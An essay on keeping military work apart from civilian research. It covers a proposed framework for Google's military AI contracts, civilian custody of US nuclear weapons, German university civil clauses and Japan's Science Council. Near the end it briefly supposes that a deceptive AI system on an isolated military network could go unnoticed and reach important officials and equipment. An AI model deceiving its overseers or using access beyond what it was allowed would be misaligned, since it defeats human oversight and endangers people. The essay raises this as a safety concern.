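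Several weapons uses would remain legal under the framework. It permits intelligence analysis that supports a human targeting decision, as long as the analysis doesn't profile people in bulk. It also permits automatic defenses against incoming missiles.

The rules for isolated networks depend on unlearning, which means further training or editing to remove an ability from a model. Turner accepts that a determined user might recover the ability. His test is whether recovery would be harder than getting a general model elsewhere. A small speech-to-text program could pass this test because it never had much ability to choose targets. A large general model probably couldn't, because fine-tuning one takes so little computing.

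The seven-member review body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke the rules, Google's chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead anyway, and AI staff would learn from an annual report how often this had happened. The body's decisions would be binding only for changes to the monitoring and suspension tools. Google signed its classified agreement despite an open letter from hundreds of employees, so this report would probably not have stopped it. But it would have given staff regular information about such contracts.

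The framework would also require the Pentagon to show its legal reasoning for any contract that allowed all lawful uses. The Pentagon would have refused Turner's terms, as he concedes, but it did let another supplier keep some control. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. The Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude at the time, which may have helped OpenAI get better terms than Google.

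### What staff can refuse

Turner's framework would let employees ask whether their project complied with the rules. If they were told that leadership had overridden a finding against the project, the company could not make them continue working on it or penalize them for requesting reassignment.

A single refusal would seldom delay the work, and a joint refusal by scarce specialists is hard to organize. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he doubted that even senior researchers could hold such a group together, because the company could offer the most important members a $15 million bonus to stay, and once a few accepted, the others would see little point in quitting. A right to refuse makes it easier for each person to refuse but doesn't keep the group together.

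### Civilian custody of nuclear weapons

The United States once kept its nuclear weapons in civilian custody while research on them continued. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the weapons from the Army's Manhattan Project in January 1947. The armed forces could take possession only on the president's order. When the Pentagon asked for custody in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, President Truman refused.

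The commission also owned the Los Alamos laboratory and produced the bombs, so civilian control did not mean less weapons work. The stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to about 300 in 1950. In 1949 most of the commissioners opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them a few months later.

Civilian custody weakened as commanders demanded weapons they could use at short notice. Truman released nine bomb cores to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War. President Eisenhower transferred most of the stockpile later in the decade, and the commission handed over the last finished weapons in 1967. By then the government was installing coded locks, which prevented unauthorized use even when the military held the weapons.

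An AI company that runs its model in its own cloud has similar custody, because it keeps the weights while soldiers can use the model. But the company's position is much weaker than the commission's was. The commission had a legal monopoly on the materials for a bomb, and the president could settle its disputes with the military. An AI company has competitors, and the Pentagon can buy from one that will install its model on a military network.

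### A law for every supplier

When a company refuses to allow a use, a rival usually makes the sale instead. A law can prevent that by applying the same ban to every company. A law can also bind the military itself, so it is the only arrangement in the table that would cover an open-weight model the Pentagon had already downloaded.

Axios reported that Congress had made little progress on such a law by late April 2026, although outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defense policy bill. Turner wrote his framework to fill the gap. The company could retire his rules if Congress passed equally strict ones with independent enforcement.

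Even a strict American law would not bind other countries' armed forces, and courts would have trouble enforcing it on secret programs. Legislators can also exempt the military, as the European Union did in its AI Act, or change their minds, as has happened repeatedly in Germany.

### Germany's civil clauses

A civil clause commits a German university to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. It bans military work without setting up another organization to take it over. In *Zeitenwende?*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats (CDU), Rieck (2024) counts about 60 universities with such clauses. In *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026) count about 70 clauses, including those of research institutes. Five German states have put the idea into law at some point, but Lower Saxony repealed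 its law in 2002 and North Rhine-Westphalia did so in 2019.

The best evidence on compliance comes from state governments' answers to parliamentary questions. The University of Bremen's clause rejects research with military uses or aims. Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Pentagon-Projekt* (2014) records that the university could not check all 4,370 projects it ran between 2003 and 2011 because it had no complete database of outside funding. A search of research contracts above €20,000 found 11 relevant to the clause, worth about €1.86 million in total.

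Most of the 11 contracts were with aerospace companies and looked civilian, such as one for a sensor to detect microbes on the International Space Station. A €20,400 study for the arms maker Rheinmetall on detecting gunmen came closest to a weapons use. These figures suggest that the university did little military work, but they can't show that the clause was the reason.

The inquiry began because the Pentagon had paid $40,000 a year in 2011 and 2012 for a doctoral position at Bremen. The student studied how meteor dust behaves in the upper atmosphere. The university never showed the project to its committees, because it considered the work basic research. The results were public, so anyone, including the Pentagon, could have used them.

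Thuringia requires its public universities to adopt civil clauses. In Thüringer Landtag's *Umsetzung der Zivilklausel an den Hochschulen in Thüringen* (2025), the state government reported that, to its knowledge, the universities had done no defense research since 2019. Seven of the 11 institutions with a review procedure had handled no cases since 2014. The University of Erfurt's ethics board had handled 205 cases, but these boards also deal with unrelated matters such as the protection of minors.

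The answer also depends on what counts as defense research. Between 2021 and 2024, the Technical University of Ilmenau received about €868,000 from a university of the German armed forces for a project on network security. The state government classified the project as general IT security.

The law does not cover the Fraunhofer Society, which runs institutes for applied research. Since 2019 its institutes in Thuringia have had at least four contracts with the Bundeswehr, worth about €3.4 million in total. The largest, at nearly €2.5 million, was for combining laser beams to reach higher power. Another came from the Bundeswehr's test center for weapons and ammunition. Fraunhofer had further contracts that it could not disclose.

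The state's answer gives no example of a project moving from a university to Fraunhofer, so it doesn't show that the clauses pushed this work there. According to Rieck, Germany began concentrating aerospace research outside the universities in 1955, long before most of the clauses. He also finds that universities had little interest in military work. The clauses seem mostly to have confirmed an existing division of labor, so there may have been little military work at the universities to displace.

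Rieck wants to relax the clauses but expects little immediate effect. He thinks the main gain would come in the longer term, from training experts whom Germany badly needs. If he is right, the clauses' largest effect on the military is a shortage of people with the relevant skills, which no one appears to have measured.

### Pressure on the clauses

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine strengthened the case against the clauses, and Bavaria went furthest in opposing them. A 2024 Bavarian law bars universities from restricting their research to civilian uses. It also let the state science ministry compel a university to work with the Bundeswehr when national security required it.

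Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the compulsory part in March 2026 because only the federal government may legislate on defense. It left the ban on civil clauses in place without ruling on whether the ban violates universities' right to govern themselves. According to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), only a university or faculty could have made that complaint, and none was among the plaintiffs.

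At the University of Kassel, 82 percent of students who voted in a ballot wanted to keep the clause, and nearly 50 professors signed a petition for it, according to *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the staff group Zivile Uni Kassel. dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reports that the university's senate still voted to change the clause that November. Stephan Theobald, an engineer and senator, defends the decision in Universität Kassel's *Zivilklausel*, a podcast episode about academic freedom and the university's autonomy.

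In Bremen, the CDU and the liberal FDP want to abolish the clause, and so does the Green politician who first proposed making it law (Böhm, *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, 2026). The German Rectors' Conference took a position between Bavaria's and the protesters' in April 2026, resolving that universities should decide for themselves how to contribute to security (HRK, *On security-related research and development at universities*, 2026).

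Opponents of the clauses often argue that nobody can separate civilian from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a member of Kassel's senate, replied that civilian goods have always had military uses, and that the purpose of the research is what counts. His test works for a laser that the Bundeswehr orders, but badly for general-purpose AI. If a university trained a language model for purely civilian reasons and published the weights, an army could fine-tune it without the university breaking its clause.

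### Japan's Science Council

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, promised in 1950 never to take part in research for war. The promise evidently did not keep out all military money, and the council repeated it in 1967 after news that the US Army had funded researchers and a physics conference in Japan.

In 2015 the Defense Ministry opened a fund for basic research that might lead to new equipment. Its budget rose from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥11 billion in 2017, according to The Japan Times (2017). The Science Council of Japan responded that March with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017). The statement affirmed the two earlier ones and objected that ministry officials, instead of outside experts, supervised the funded projects. It asked every university to set up a review of proposals that might serve military research.

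The commentator Yoshiko Sakurai describes all three statements as rejecting military research forever. This exaggerates the 2017 statement, which left decisions about particular projects to each university. Another article in The Japan Times (2017) pointed out that the statement also had no legal force, although the council had great influence among academics.

University applications to the fund fell from 58 in 2015 to 23 in 2016 and 12 in 2018. Most of the fall came before the 2017 statement, perhaps because few proposals had succeeded in the first year, or because the council had already begun debating the fund. The statement probably helped keep applications low for some years, but they have since risen. Companies and government institutes could apply throughout, and the council's promises never applied to Japan's arms makers.

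The government has also pressured the council itself. JFSS's *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia* recounts that Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of its 105 nominees in 2020. He gave no specific reason, so the link to military research is only a suspicion. In 2025 parliament passed a law that turned the council from a government body into a separate corporation, with auditors appointed by the prime minister.

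### "Someone else will do it"

People who defend military work often argue that refusing it is pointless because someone else will do it. They assume that the substitute will be equally good and available without delay, and that one organization's refusal will not change what others decide.

People who refuse weapons work are hardest to replace when their skills are scarce. Only a few dozen people were fully experienced in designing American nuclear weapons, so a laboratory could not easily have replaced a group that quit. Frontier AI also depends on scarce researchers, but the military needs them less once it has a finished model, and by 2026 it could choose among several. A replacement can also be worse for everyone else, because a contract that one developer refuses may go to another that takes fewer precautions.

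The assumption of no delay was wrong in Anthropic's case, though the old model kept running while the Pentagon moved to new ones. A few months' delay has little value if whoever refuses only wants to keep AI out of weapons permanently. It is worth more if a legislature is about to vote on limits, or if engineers need the time to fix a dangerous fault.

The effect on others is the hardest to predict. Suppose three companies make suitable closed models, and the best open model the military is willing to use is six months behind them. If one company refuses, the military has to wait only if the other two refuse as well. Suppose each of them has a 50 percent chance of refusing, independently of the other:

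Expected delay = 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 months = 1.5 months

If the first refusal encourages the others and raises each one's chance of refusing to 70 percent, the expected delay almost doubles, to 2.9 months. If they instead see an opportunity to win business and that chance falls to 20 percent, the expected delay shrinks to about a week.

Events in 2026 were closer to the discouraging case, since other companies soon signed agreements with the Pentagon. Emil Michael called these agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic, according to an article Turner quotes. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably made the next refusal less effective. The coalition Turner hoped for might have reversed this, but other companies had seen the government punish Anthropic for its defiance. A formal pact among competitors might also bring an antitrust case.

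Even if all three assumptions hold, it follows only that refusing would not change the outcome. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If George refused, a more enthusiastic chemist would take the job and push the research further. Under a moral theory that counts only consequences, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons.

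### Reasons that don't depend on containment

Williams's example shows why a person or institution might not want to contribute to weapons work that will go ahead anyway. Separation serves that purpose only if they stop contributing. Google's researchers still contribute, even those who never learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini. As Turner puts it, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility." MIT had a stronger claim to have ended its contribution when it gave up the missile laboratory, although it kept sending students there.

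Protecting openness is the best reason for a university to keep military work separate. Brosius and colleagues warn that military research brings secrecy and bans on publication, and gives funders more influence over which topics are studied. German universities already get about 28 percent of their money from outside grants and contracts, so researchers have a strong incentive to follow the funding. The Science Council of Japan also wanted universities to stay open to foreign researchers and students.

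These concerns support a ban on secret research more strongly than a ban on military money. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) lists the terms of the Japanese fund, which promised free publication, no secret material and no interference by program officers. The council doubted that the ministry would stay out of the research, but a university could accept such money on the condition that the ministry did. Openness is also a weak reason for separation at a company like OpenAI or Google, which already keeps its best models' weights secret.

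Separation can also make responsibility clearer. When a laboratory has its own board and its own weapons contracts, voters and courts know whom to hold responsible. A long supply chain obscures responsibility because the developer, the integrator and the military unit can each blame another. Turner warns Google that an appeals court recently upheld a $42 million verdict against a military contractor over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. No court has yet held an AI company similarly liable. The risk of liability could lead companies to supervise military uses more closely, or to put an integrator between themselves and the soldier.

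### What separation costs

An institution that gives up military work also loses its say in how others do it. While MIT owned its missile laboratory, a committee that included students and faculty could question the lab's contracts. After the split, students and faculty could only protest outside. Brosius and colleagues want most military research done outside public universities, while the universities openly study its misuse. Campus critics would then be independent, but without security clearances they might know too little to be useful.

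People who object are often the first to leave, which makes the remaining staff more willing to do military work. When Turner left, Google lost the person who had written its most detailed proposal for limits. He thinks the objectors who stayed had not won a single binding term, so the loss is small. That seems fair for this contract, but it may be less true of decisions that staff influence before they become public, such as Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest after an ethics review.

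Separation can also leave the military with powerful models and too few people who understand how those models fail. Deception is hard to spot on an isolated network, and Turner also worries that a military network would give a deceptive AI system access to important officials and equipment. He hopes that the military will build its own expertise with help from the government's AI testing center. Until it does, a company that keeps its safety researchers away from military work makes accidents more likely.

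Finally, separation can weaken a country's military relative to its rivals. Someone who thinks that American or German forces protect democracy has good reason to want them to have the best technology. Open research adds to this concern, because a university that refuses to work with its own country's defense ministry may still publish results that a hostile army can use.

How much refusing military work harms a country's defense depends, like the replaceability argument, on whether another supplier can do the work equally well and at once. If one can, the refusal does little harm. If refusing would seriously weaken the country, the substitutes must be worse or slower, so the refusal can also limit weapons use. Critics therefore can't consistently argue that the same refusal would seriously weaken the country but could not limit weapons use.

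Separation can be worth having for most universities even if it delays no weapons, because it makes their research more open and probably has only small drawbacks. The case is much weaker for an AI company that sells the military the same model its civilian researchers build. Separation gives such a company little openness or moral distance, and the company may no longer see how its model behaves in war.
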